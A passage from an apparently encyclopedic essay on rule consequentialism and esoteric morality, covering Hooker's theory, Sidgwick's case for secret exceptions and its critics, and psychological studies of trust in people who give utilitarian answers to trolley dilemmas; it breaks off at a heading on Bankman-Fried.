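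Hooker thinks the best code would contain familiar bans on physically attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It would require people to take special responsibility for their children and friends, and to do good for others in general. It would also require people to prevent disasters, and this rule would override the others when they conflict with it. Neither the duty to do good nor the duty to prevent disasters could require sacrifices that, added up over a person's whole life, are more than "significant".

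### The promise, the surgeon and the donor

In Smart's desert island case, a survivor has promised a dying man to give money to a jockey club, though a hospital would do more good with it. Breaking the promise looks harmless because nobody will find out. For Hooker, the secrecy makes no difference, because the test is what would happen if nine people in ten accepted a rule that allowed such breaches. Dying people would know that a promise made in private was worth little, and would lose the comfort of relying on one. A code without the exception is also easier to teach. So it seems the survivor must keep the promise.

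The disaster rule complicates this verdict. Hooker counts a single death as a disaster when preventing it means breaking a fairly minor promise, and a fortune could save many lives. The limit on self-sacrifice doesn't help the jockey club either, because the money never belonged to the survivor. If we read the disaster rule this broadly, it would require almost anyone who handled a rich person's will to send the estate to a hospital. Few people would trust a will under such a rule, so the best code presumably contains a narrower one, perhaps covering emergencies but not constant needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that rule consequentialists may need to be clearer about what counts as a disaster.

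In the surgeon case, we can compare a code that bans killing patients with one that lets surgeons kill a patient whenever they can secretly save five others. If people knew that most surgeons accepted the second code, many would stay away from hospitals. Some surgeons would also wrongly convince themselves that the transplants would work. The ban has better consequences, so the killing is wrong even in the rare case where it would stay secret and save all five. Five deaths are terrible, but the threshold for a disaster is presumably much higher when preventing it means killing an innocent person. If five deaths were enough, patients would have the same reason to be afraid as under the second code.

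Hooker can say that operating would be wrong, as most people believe, whereas Hare could say only that surgeons should be very reluctant to do it. But Hooker's explanation depends on how people would react. Each operation saves a net four lives, so if nobody were frightened and no surgeon abused the permission, most people would have a better chance of survival under the second code. Someone who thinks that the sixth patient has a claim not to be killed wouldn't expect that claim to disappear if people were less frightened.

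The donor's case depends on how hard it is to teach generosity. A code that required no giving would leave a great deal of good undone. Requiring as much giving as act utilitarianism does would do enormous good if people kept to it, but children care mostly about themselves and a few other people, so getting nine in ten of them to internalise such a rule would be extremely hard. Somewhere in between, the burden of teaching a stricter rule starts to outweigh the benefit. Hooker concludes that people must help those in greater need even if their sacrifices add up to a significant loss over their lives. He says we should assess these sacrifices "aggregately, not iteratively", so the donor should consider everything they have already given up, and not just whether another $100 is a small loss compared with a life. The donor may buy the new shoes if they have already given a great deal, but must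 send the money if they have given almost nothing.

The parent with the school fees also fares better under this theory. Children need someone who knows them well to take a sustained interest in them, so the best code requires parents to do this. If the parent has done her share for strangers over her life, she is permitted to pay the fees, and unlike Parfit's Clare, she does nothing wrong that needs excusing.

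Hooker's theory still requires more than most people are prepared to give. The duty to do good also favours larger benefits over smaller ones, and the worse off over the better off, so a donor would need a good reason to prefer the local hospice to a more effective charity abroad. The limit on giving rests on a guess about what children can be taught. If schools could teach them to give away a third of their income without much distress, the theory might well require that much.

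In other cases the theory may require too little. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines Molly, who could prevent hundreds of children from going blind by giving Oxfam her entire fortune. Hooker's rule seems to let her keep much of it. The reviewer doubts this fits our considered intuitions, since we also think people should sometimes give up their own projects for a much greater good.

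### Rule worship

Smart accused what he called restricted utilitarianism, an earlier form of this theory, of rule worship. He adapted Mill's example of the nautical almanac by supposing that the sun and moon occasionally behaved irregularly, so that the almanac gave a ship's position correctly only 99% of the time, while a long calculation always got it right. A navigator who had done the calculation, and was sure of it, would be foolish to go on using the almanac's figure. Smart thought the same of anyone who keeps a moral rule knowing that breaking it would prevent misery.

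Hooker replies that the best code includes the disaster rule, so nobody has to keep a trivial promise while someone dies. That rule doesn't cover misery that falls short of disaster. In those cases Hooker accepts that we should sometimes keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good, and ordinary opinion about promises supports him.

Smart's comparison also assumes that acts are right or wrong independently of the rules, as a ship has a position independently of the almanac the navigator uses to find it. Hooker denies this. He thinks an act is wrong because the best rules forbid it, so no further calculation could show that it was really right. Similarly, the rules of tennis may exist to produce good matches, but an umpire can't call an out ball in because that would make the match better. Susan Wolf makes a similar argument that the point of morality as a social practice can be to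 produce the greatest good without that being the point of anyone's life. Smart could answer that misery matters more than tennis, and that people who could prevent it need a better reason not to than the rules of a practice. Whether Hooker can give them one depends on his argument for the theory as a whole.

### The collapse objection

The opposite worry is that rule consequentialism requires exactly the same acts as act utilitarianism. If stealing would do more good than harm in some unusual situation, a rule that says "don't steal, except in situations like this" seems better than a plain ban. We can add such an exception for every case in which keeping a rule would not be best, until the rules require whatever act would do the most good, just as act utilitarianism does.

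The collapse objection would succeed if Hooker judged rules by the results of perfect compliance, but he judges them by the results of teaching and accepting them. People would find it hard to learn a ban on stealing with hundreds of exceptions, and easy to persuade themselves that one of the exceptions applied. Their neighbours would know this and take more precautions against theft. A single instruction to maximise the good, in place of all the rules, would be easier to teach, but Hooker thinks it would destroy trust, because everyone would know that it sometimes requires killing and stealing. Woodard (2008) criticises rule consequentialism on other grounds, but thinks that Hooker has answered the collapse objection "decisively".

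The reply seems to work, and the disaster rule doesn't undermine it. Act utilitarianism requires a lie whenever lying would do even slightly more good, whereas the disaster rule applies only when far more is at stake. But Hooker's reply uses the same facts about bias and trust that led Hare to recommend simple principles, so the code Hooker wants people to learn will look much like the one Hare's archangel would teach. The two will disagree mainly about whether following that code can be wrong.

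### Ideal rules that other people do not keep

Rules that would be best if nearly everyone accepted them may work badly when few people do. In an example from Hooker's book, ten people fall off a ship and ten others on deck can each throw lifejackets. If everyone on deck accepted a rule to throw one each, all ten people in the water would be saved. At 90% acceptance, one would drown. A rule to keep throwing lifejackets while anyone needs one would still save all ten, and it also works if only one person helps. Hooker and Fletcher confirm that the duties to do good and prevent disaster don't stop at one's fair share.

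David Lyons argued in 1965 that rule consequentialism unfairly requires people to make sacrifices even when too few others make them for the sacrifices to do any good. Suppose 100 households share a well during a drought, and the well will last the summer only if at least 90 of them stop watering their gardens. If it lasts, every household gains 10 units of well-being, and each household that stops watering loses 1. When 90 households keep a rule against watering, the village gains 1,000 units and loses 90, for a net gain of 910. When only 20 keep it, the well runs dry and those households lose a total of 20 units for nothing. Now suppose we add an exception that allows watering when stopping would do no good, and that teaching the exception lowers the village's total well-being by 2 units.

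| Rule | 90 households accept it | 20 households accept it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never water in a drought | 910 | −20 | 445 |
| Never water in a drought, unless stopping would do no good | 908 | −2 | 453 |

Hooker evaluates rules by the consequences of 90% of people accepting them. At that level of acceptance, nobody needs an exception for when many others keep watering, and teaching it would take some effort, so his formula selects the strict rule against watering. In a village where 80 households are still watering their roses, that rule requires the other 20 to let theirs die. Douglas Portmore objects that nobody has sufficient reason to make such a sacrifice.

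Michael Ridge proposes choosing the rules with the highest average value across all levels of acceptance. In the two cases above, averaging would select the rule with the exception. But Hooker and Fletcher show that a single unusual figure can distort an average. They imagine a code worth 100 whether 1%, 50% or 100% of people accept it, and a rival worth −10 at the first two levels and 323 at the third. The rival has the higher average, 101 to 100, although it is much worse unless everyone accepts it.

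Hooker and Fletcher would rather rely on the other rules in the code. Ridge pointed out that urging good rules on other people seems arrogant when 90% already accept them, but may be a duty when only 60% do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the duty to do good already requires urging the rules on others if this would help enough without too much sacrifice. Their reply doesn't work for the villagers, because watering their own roses benefits nobody else.

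Parfit, who came to defend rule consequentialism, suggested that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good. This seems the best answer, and Hooker could probably accept it without giving up the 90% test. A general exception for pointless sacrifices is easy to teach and applies to many rules. It would also be useful in a world with 90% acceptance, because the people who reject the code might live in the same village. But the exception doesn't cover sacrifices that do a little good. If each dry garden saved water worth half a unit to the other households, the strict rule might still require people to lose 1 unit to give others that half.

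### Fit with moral convictions

Hooker argues that his theory fits our considered moral convictions better than other theories do, while also giving them an impartial justification. He doesn't rest his case on the claim that we should produce as much good as possible. His method is called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they agree. Act utilitarianism does badly by this test because of its verdicts on the surgeon and the shoes. Ross's list of separate duties may fit our convictions about as well as Hooker's code does, but it doesn't identify a single principle behind them.

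Parfit also relied on this argument, and on another about acts that harm many people very slightly. One person's pollution may make no noticeable difference to anyone, so it is hard to explain why it is wrong by its own effects. Rule consequentialists can say it is wrong because the best rules would forbid it.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Hooker's theory has much advantage over a sophisticated act consequentialism. Act consequentialists can already recommend rules and friendships, and can make their theory less demanding by not requiring people to maximise the good. Dropping that requirement would let the donor buy the shoes, but it wouldn't make it wrong to kill the sixth patient. The reviewer accepts that Hooker's theory will appeal to people who are sure that some acts are simply wrong.

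In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker discusses an argument that should appeal more to utilitarians. If the goal of morality is to produce good consequences, we might infer that the best moral theory is the one whose acceptance would have the best consequences. One objection is that rule consequentialism is incoherent, because someone who cares above all about good consequences seems to have no reason to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. The argument may also show only that rule consequentialism is useful to believe, not that it is true.

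Hooker avoids the incoherence by relying on fit instead. He thinks a person's basic moral motive can be to act in impartially defensible ways. If she also believes that acting on the best rules is impartially defensible, she can keep a promise without contradicting herself, even when breaking it would do more good.

This is a good defence of rule consequentialism, but it doesn't reconcile utilitarianism with commonsense morality. Hooker treats our convictions about the surgeon as evidence against act utilitarianism, while a committed act utilitarian thinks we should give them up. Hooker chooses rules out of an impartial concern for well-being, though even there he departs from utilitarianism by giving priority to the worst off. He rejects the claim that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He also chose his theory partly because it agrees with commonsense morality,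 so that agreement will not surprise an act utilitarian.

Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, still discusses the old objections of collapse, rule worship and incoherence, along with the charge that the theory is too idealised. Jussi Suikkanen's *Act and Rule Consequentialism* (2025) tries to meet such objections with a hybrid theory, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome relative to the agent. Everyone's well-being and the agent's acting from a virtue both count towards the outcome's value. The virtues are roughly the traits that people would have if they internalised the best code, provided that these traits are also desirable in the world as it is.

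On the ship, the value of saving nine more people outweighs any virtue in throwing only one lifejacket, so the passenger should keep throwing. Suikkanen's theory can forbid the surgeon to kill only if the virtue shown in refusing outweighs the extra lives. He admits that he hasn't specified how much acting from virtue counts. If it counts for little, the theory will require almost the same acts as act consequentialism, and if it counts for a lot, almost the same acts as rule consequentialism. He proposes setting the weight by consulting our moral convictions. But any weight large enough to protect the sixth patient makes one surgeon's virtue matter more than four lives, which a utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally can't accept.

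## Secret exceptions and whether the theory should be made public

Hooker judges a moral code by what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it, so its rules have to work when people know about them. Act utilitarianism has no such restriction, so it has to count some acts as right that do good only if they are kept secret. Sidgwick worked out the implications in Book IV, chapter V, section 3 of *The Methods of Ethics*, which has become the standard text on the subject.

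### Exceptions for everyone and exceptions for a few

Sidgwick starts with a voter who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. A utilitarian has two main objections to lying: it harms the person who believes the lie, and it makes people trust one another less. Neither counts against this lie, because misleading the questioner does good, and if people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot only becomes more secret. This reasoning holds for every voter, so a utilitarian can want everyone to accept it. Although the voter hides his vote, he therefore doesn't need to hide the rule he follows, which is just a more complicated and more useful rule about lying.

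Other exceptions do good only because few people make them. An army might break a bridge that a single traveller can cross safely. Similarly, it would be a disaster if everyone stayed celibate, but one celibate person harms nobody, because plenty of others want children. Kant held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Sidgwick agreed that an act can be right for one person only if it is right for everyone in similar circumstances. But he thought these circumstances could include the belief that few other people will do the same.

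Lying is harder to excuse in this way than celibacy. We can all agree openly that people may stay single, because agreeing won't weaken anyone's desire to marry. But moral disapproval of lying depends on the belief that lying is wrong. If we all agreed that people may lie as long as few others do, that disapproval would fade and lying would become common, so the liar can rely on other people's honesty only while they reject his reasoning.

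Smart's desert island case involves an exception like this. The survivor, who gives a hospital the money he promised to give to a jockey club, can't want everyone to accept a rule that permits it. His breach seems harmless only because most people think such promises are binding.

Sidgwick thought this reasoning might be sound in society as it was. But he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that breaking a useful rule would do no harm on the whole. The risks of moral innovation, such as setting a bad example, are also greater when the innovator doesn't claim to have a better rule.

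### Acts that are right only if hidden

Sidgwick expected practical doubts more often about exceptions that would be good rules in a society of enlightened utilitarians but might do harm in the existing one. For example, an exception might be safe only for people with unusual intelligence or self-control. A utilitarian who makes such an exception has to consider who will hear about it and what they will do.

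Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to defend it in public. He also thought that it may be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another, and that if someone can count on perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to a friend.

An invented example shows how this last conclusion could be true. Suppose a lie does 10 units of good, but would do 500 units of harm if it were discovered and encouraged other people to lie. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected harm is 5 units, so the lie is worth telling. Now suppose the liar recommends such lies to a friend, which raises the chance of discovery to 3%. The conversation adds 10 units of expected harm, so unless it does enough good to offset that, the recommendation is wrong even though the lie was right.

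Most people think that secrecy can't make a wrong act right. Sidgwick thought that utilitarians should generally want them to keep thinking so, because public disapproval can't restrain wrongdoing that nobody knows about, and because people who conceal things tend to become less truthful. He therefore concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He added that a utilitarian might even reasonably want "the vulgar" to avoid the whole theory, because they would probably get its complicated calculations wrong.

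A right act may also be one that other people should condemn. Sidgwick's example is rebellion. Most people think it is sometimes necessary, but also that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders if it fails, since otherwise people would rebel without good reason. Sidgwick thought this policy needs a strong body of opinion that rebels are wrong, not just mistaken about their chances. So a utilitarian might be right to join a rebellion and also right not to challenge his neighbours' disapproval of it. Sidgwick regretted such conflicts of opinion because they weaken morality's hold on people. These conflicts would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, since everyone would reason from the same principles.

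### Government House utilitarianism

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a colonial governor. Under it, a few people know the real reasons for the rules and manage everyone else by encouraging useful beliefs. In *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, Voiron and Puumala (2025) say the charge is that utilitarianism may justify an elite in exercising paternalistic and manipulative power.

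On Sidgwick's own view, the gap between the few and the many is narrower than this suggests. Harrison (2001) points out in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism* that if commonsense morality is unconsciously utilitarian, ordinary people already know what they ought to do. But they would know only the ordinary rules, while the elite would keep the explanation and the exceptions to itself.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer 2010; published in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013) defends Sidgwick's conclusions and illustrates each with a case. In one, a soldier with two small children deserts, an offense with a fixed penalty of life imprisonment. Only one or two trusted people know. The general quietly gives him duties behind the lines and orders his officers to destroy the records. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would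 fight less well, so the general's mercy does good only as long as it stays secret.

Another case is the duty to give. If utilitarians told everyone to give away all they could spare, few people would do it, and some might become cynical about morality altogether. Asking for 10% of people's incomes might raise far more. If so, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think utilitarians should ask for 10% in public but give more themselves. If someone who could meet the higher standard asks them privately, they should say what they really think.

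In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Bryan Caplan suspects that this is why Singer, who once defended a much more demanding duty, now asks the public for about 10%. Whether or not Caplan is right, defending secrecy invites this suspicion. People who know that a philosopher thinks it can be right to understate our duties have reason to wonder whether he means what he says about them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept that a surgeon should kill one patient to save four others if the killing is certain to stay secret and won't tempt the surgeon to kill again. They suggest that this seems unacceptable because it is one of the rare acts that are right only in perfect secrecy. Since real surgeons never have such certainty, it is probably best to tell them, even in private, never to consider it. The deserter case supports the defence better, because many people who aren't utilitarians would sympathise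 with the general, while few would sympathise with the surgeon even if the killing stayed secret.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of the practical worry behind Williams's charge. They imagine colonial administrators who discuss how to govern the local people without ever consulting them. Such administrators will tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best, just as other elites find it easy to justify their own privileges. A society also works better when its members share a moral code and trust one another, and it can hardly teach children a code in secret. If well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences, deceiving people who want honesty makes them worse off even if they never find out. For these reasons, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think utilitarians should avoid secrecy in most cases.

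Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, also argues that any moral theory imposes burdens, and that those who bear a burden usually know best how heavy it is. An elite that doesn't consult them is therefore likely to misjudge its own rules. Sidgwick's defence of the sexual double standard is a good example, since women could have told him about the harm he overlooked.

Cholbi goes further, arguing that nobody can justify a theory without opening all of it to public scrutiny. One might object that an elite could ask people how the rules affect them without revealing the theory behind the rules. Cholbi replies that if the elite has to take people's judgments about burdens seriously, it has no good reason to ignore what they think of the rest of the theory. This is a good reason to ask people about the whole theory, but it doesn't seem to show that the theory is unjustified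 until someone asks them.

### The publicity condition

Some philosophers object to secrecy on more general grounds. The publicity condition requires a morality to be fit to be taught and acknowledged openly. John Rawls thought that people choosing principles of justice should assume that everyone will know those principles. Bernard Gert held that morality is a public system that everyone whose behaviour it covers can understand. Kurt Baier went further and called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms.

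De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a definition can't settle the matter. The general can reasonably ask whether he ought to spare the deserter in secret, and it doesn't help to tell him that "morality" means a public code. They still require moral judgments to be universal. The general must be willing for anyone in a similar position to do the same, but a position is similar only if the act will also stay secret.

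In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) distinguishes three versions of the condition. The weakest rules out any theory that could, in some possible circumstances, require everyone not to accept it. A stronger version rules out any theory that could require even one person not to accept it. Rawls's version is stronger still, because people must also be able to acknowledge openly to one another that they accept the theory.

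Eggleston thinks even the weakest version of the publicity condition begs the question against utilitarianism. People can't usually choose what to believe, so a theory can require people not to accept it only by requiring acts that change their beliefs, such as teaching children something else. The condition therefore amounts to a ban on certain acts, whatever good they would do, and utilitarians reject bans of that kind. Eggleston allows that such a ban might be part of a rival moral theory, but then its defenders have to argue for that theory.

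Eggleston also argues that the condition is far too demanding:

1. A theory fails the weakest version of the condition if, in any possible circumstances, it requires an act that would cause everyone to stop accepting it.
2. Almost every plausible theory includes some duty that can outweigh the duty to keep people believing the theory. For example, commonsense morality requires us to prevent a disaster if we can do so without great cost to ourselves.
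3. For any such duty, we can imagine a case in which fulfilling it would cause everyone to stop accepting the theory.
4. The theory requires the act in that case, so it fails the condition.
5. A theory can pass only if it ranks people's continued acceptance of it above everything else, including innocent lives.
6. It is unreasonable to demand this of a theory, so we should reject the condition.

Eggleston thinks that even Kant's theory fails, since someone might be able to avoid lying only by doing something that would cause everyone to stop accepting the theory. Cholbi replies that people who all accept a theory might agree not to use it during an emergency, as a constitution may let a president suspend some of its provisions. But in Eggleston's cases people stop accepting the theory, so this reply doesn't seem to address those cases.

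The argument succeeds against a publicity condition that covers every possible circumstance, but it helps utilitarians less than it seems to. Commonsense morality requires people to undermine belief in it only in bizarre emergencies, whereas utilitarianism might require this all the time because people are biased and bad at predicting consequences. Eggleston grants that a condition limited to the actual world might be useful for comparing theories, and quotes David Brink's view that a theory is less plausible if it violates publicity in the actual world.

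De Lazari-Radek and Singer use a case like Eggleston's against Hooker, who had rejected Sidgwick's view as "paternalistic duplicity". In their case, an army's soldiers can follow only very simple rules, so its survival depends on their holding their posts until ordered to retreat. One brilliant soldier correctly sees that resistance is useless and escapes. A television reporter asks why he left his post. If he explains his reasoning, other soldiers will start judging for themselves and the country will fall. Hooker's own rule about preventing disasters seems to require the soldier to lie about his moral reasons.

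Hooker defends the publicity requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He points out that on standard act consequentialism, the act with the best consequences may be one that others should blame and even punish, because doing so may also have the best consequences. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer want public rules to guide our decisions. If nobody should blame people who follow the best public rules, he argues, there is strong reason to think those rules determine what is permissible. An act utilitarian can reply that whether to blame someone depends on the effects of blaming them. This is consistent, but it means that calling an act wrong gives people less guidance than they expect about how to treat one another.

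### Theories that tell people to believe something else

Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory. Utilitarianism would be self-effacing if people who believed it produced less well-being than people who believed commonsense morality. Utilitarians would then have a duty to bring about, if they could, a world in which no one believed utilitarianism.

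Williams thought this left utilitarians with nothing to defend. He argued that if utilitarianism is true, and some plausible facts hold, it is better that people not believe it, and that if it is false, this is certainly better. Either way, it is better that nobody believes it. Eggleston replies that Williams uses "better" in two senses. In the first case, disbelief is better because it has better effects. In the second, it is better because it avoids a mistake, though a mistaken belief can still have good effects.

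Parfit likewise distinguished the theory we morally ought to try to believe from the theory most likely to be true. If believing utilitarianism makes people careless about promises, that is a reason not to spread it, but it is not evidence that utilitarianism is false. Parfit did think that if the best theory were self-effacing, the truth would be "depressingly convoluted".

This reply seems right, but it answers only the objection that utilitarianism is false because it is harmful. It doesn't address the objection of someone who rejects the theory because of what it implies about the surgeon.

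Utilitarianism is also unlikely to be completely self-effacing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Parfit that it probably requires only some people to believe something else. They think that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick made the world better by being utilitarians, and doubt that the world would improve if no utilitarians were left. Their view is plausible, but it brings back the division between the few and the many that Williams objected to.

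### Protecting a useful mistake

Utilitarians can justify ordinary rules indirectly without hiding their theory. Cholbi distinguishes indirect theories, which everyone may believe even if they usually decide by simpler rules, from esoteric theories, which some people ought not to believe. Hare's two-level theory is indirect but not esoteric, because people may know why their principles are useful and still feel strongly about them.

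But ordinary rules may work best when people believe they are binding in themselves. Suppose that people who believe this about promises wrongly break one in a hundred, while people who value promises only for their effects wrongly break three. A utilitarian then has a reason to protect the first group's belief, even though utilitarianism implies that it is mistaken. An argument meant to reconcile people to utilitarianism therefore gives utilitarians a reason not to tell people about the theory, and this reason gets stronger the more good the belief does.

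The reason is not always decisive, because believing that rules are binding in themselves protects bad rules as well as good ones. A Victorian who thought the sexual double standard was binding in itself had no reason to ask what it did to women. If people know what a rule is for, they are more likely to notice when it fails. So a utilitarian has to weigh the extra broken promises against the harm done by bad rules that nobody would question.

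Voiron and Puumala describe how someone might protect a useful mistake today. One person's greenhouse gas emissions may make no expected difference to the harm from climate change, in which case an act consequentialist has no climate-related reason to cut them. But if everyone thinks this way, the result could be terrible. Voiron and Puumala suggest that consequentialists could tell the public that everyone must cut their emissions whatever difference it makes, exaggerate the harm each person does, or just avoid criticising others who defend such principles. They rule out deception about scientific facts and don't think researchers should use these methods in their research. They also admit that their view might allow someone to urge others to cut emissions and then secretly fly to a distant island.

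Keeping quiet is the mildest of these methods, and commonsense morality often allows it. A utilitarian at a wedding, for example, needn't say that vows matter only because of their effects. But teaching people a moral principle one believes to be false is a kind of lying, which commonsense morality generally condemns. A utilitarian who protects commonsense morality in this way therefore breaks one of its rules. The conformity claim, that utilitarians should almost always do what commonsense morality says, would then be false of how they talk about morality, even if it were true of everything else they did.

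Someone who can't tell anybody about a planned exception also can't get an independent second opinion, which is one of the best protections against bad judgment. A small group of insiders could consult one another, but they would tend to share the same interests, like the administrators. So even if some acts are right only when hidden, people have good reason to distrust their own judgment that they have found one.

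## Whether people who accept utilitarianism keep ordinary rules

The conformity claim is about what utilitarians should do in practice. People who make it usually also want to reassure us that utilitarians will in fact keep ordinary rules, which is a prediction. Someone could have excellent utilitarian reasons to keep promises and still break more of them than other people. There is little evidence about whether utilitarians keep ordinary rules. Psychologists have mostly studied members of the public who give utilitarian-sounding answers to surveys, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known avowed utilitarian to have broken the rules on a large scale, is a single case.

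### Willingness to harm and concern for strangers

Psychologists once measured how utilitarian people are by giving them dilemmas about runaway trolleys. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save five workers is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Several studies found that people who approve of pushing him tend to score higher on psychopathy, which is surprising if their approval is supposed to reflect a utilitarian's equal concern for everyone.

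In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that these dilemmas capture only half of utilitarianism. On their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, people rate how much they agree with each of nine statements, from 1 to 7. Four are about instrumental harm, or harming innocent people for the greater good. One of these says it is permissible to torture an innocent person if that is necessary to stop a bomb killing hundreds. The other five are about impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's well-being even when this requires great personal sacrifice. One says we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure.

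To build the scale, the researchers collected 94 statements and had eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, review them. They then gave 77 statements to 960 people online and looked at which answers went together. Answers about harm and answers about beneficence formed separate groups. In a new sample of 282 people, the correlation between the two halves of the final scale was 0.14, so a person's score on one half accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Fifty people scored above the midpoint on both halves, while 114 did so on only one.

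The two halves also go with different personalities. People with more empathic concern tended to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm, and only harm was linked with psychopathy. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may therefore have no particular interest in helping strangers, so his behaviour is not evidence about utilitarians. Among moral philosophers, however, the two halves were closely associated, which makes sense because a philosopher who accepts the theory has to accept both.

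We can learn little from the scale about promises and honesty. An early version included statements about both, but Kahane and colleagues dropped them, partly because few people of any outlook think it is always wrong to lie or break a promise. The remaining statements are mostly about what is right or obligatory, not what the person would do. Hare could have agreed that it is right to harm an innocent person when this really is necessary to save several others, and still have wanted everyone to be raised to feel horror at doing it. Railton's Juan, who loves his wife and thinks the world is better for such love, might reject the statement that people should not favour those close to them. He would then score as less utilitarian than he is.

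### How far people trust someone who would sacrifice one to save five

Even a utilitarian who behaves perfectly well has a reason to care what others think of her, because people who distrust her will not cooperate with her. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether a person's answer to a trolley dilemma affects how much others trust them. In their first experiment, 195 Americans read two people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. One said that killing is just wrong, and the other that it is better to save five lives than one. Participants rated the person who refused to push as much more moral and more trustworthy, with average ratings differing by about 1.1 standard deviations (*d*) on both measures.

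Later experiments used a trust game. An investor receives a small sum and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to give back, so the investor profits only if the partner is trustworthy. Participants always played the investor and knew how their partner had answered the dilemma. In one version of the dilemma, a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor, so nobody has to push him.

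| Dilemma and stakes | Participants | Share of money sent to someone who rejected the sacrifice | Share sent to someone who endorsed it | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Pushing, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor, imaginary money | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |

In each of these three experiments, between 65% and 80% of participants preferred someone who had rejected the sacrifice as a partner. In another experiment, with 292 people, participants thought better of the character of someone who endorsed pushing if that person had found the decision very difficult, though they did not send that person significantly more money. Hare's view that decent people would sacrifice someone only with great repugnance therefore fits at least what participants said about character.

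The preference is weaker when a utilitarian favours strangers over family, and it apparently depends on the role the utilitarian would fill. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 people in all. In the first, 192 people read one of two stories. In one, a woman spent the weekend either cheering up her lonely mother or helping to rebuild houses after a flood. In the other, a grandmother gave $2,000 either to her grandson for car repairs or to a malaria charity. Participants thought the women who chose strangers were less loyal than those who chose family (*d* = 1.61) and would make worse friends (0.87) and spouses (0.97), but rated them as equally moral and better suited to be president (0.42).

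The main result of the 2016 experiments has held up in similar tests. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and records it as successful. But a larger preregistered study by Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, got different results. The researchers recruited 1,400 people and excluded 470, mostly for failing a comprehension question that the researchers later thought confusing, though the conclusions were the same with everyone included. Participants played trust games with partners who had answered versions of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, where a doctor can save a room full of patients by venting the gas onto one soldier.

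Participants trusted partners more if those partners agreed with them. The researchers estimate that participants who favoured venting the gas sent about 2.7 more credits out of ten to a partner who also favoured it than to one who did not. Participants who opposed venting sent about 1.5 fewer credits to a partner who favoured it than to one who did not. Most people favoured venting, so the utilitarian partners received more overall. Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed a pilot study that included the footbridge dilemma, and they note that it also appears in later work by Everett's group. In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, participants who endorsed the sacrifice generally showed no preference.

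So a utilitarian probably loses trust mainly by defending harms that most people condemn. The risk of losing trust gives her a reason not to harm the surgeon's sixth patient, in addition to the harm itself. It also gives her a reason not to say what she thinks of the case, which is less reassuring to people deciding whether to trust her.

### Whether the distrust is deserved

*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who reject the sacrifice really are more trustworthy. In the first study, 72 people answered the trapdoor dilemma and then played the trust game as the partner, with 60 real cents to divide. Those who rejected the sacrifice gave back 33% on average, and those who endorsed it gave back 34%. In a second study, 146 people could give some of their 20 cents to a stranger who could not repay them. Those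 who rejected the sacrifice gave 22% and those who endorsed it gave 24%, although other participants had expected those who rejected it to give more.

These results count against the idea that people who endorse the sacrifice are generally selfish or untrustworthy. But 72 people are too few to rule out a modest difference, and sharing a few cents with a stranger is very different from keeping a burdensome promise when nobody is looking. Capraro and colleagues also describe another study, which used imaginary money. It too found no difference in trustworthiness, but people who rejected the sacrifice cooperated more in a group of four.

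Even a large difference would not show how accepting utilitarianism affects people. A callous person may approve of pushing the stranger because he is callous, and would behave just as badly if he had never heard of the theory. Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that patients whose brain damage stops them from using emotional responses in their decisions are more likely to endorse pushing, as are people who do well on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A survey that records only whether people endorse pushing groups these people together, though they probably treat their friends differently.

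Comparing utilitarian philosophers with other philosophers would at least involve people who accept the theory, but those who choose utilitarianism may have been different to begin with. A better test would randomly assign students to a course that defends utilitarianism or to one on another subject, then track for several years whether they repay loans and turn up when they said they would. It would also need to record how much they give to charity, since a utilitarian could reasonably accept a few more broken promises in return for many lives saved.

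### Bankman-Fried and FTX

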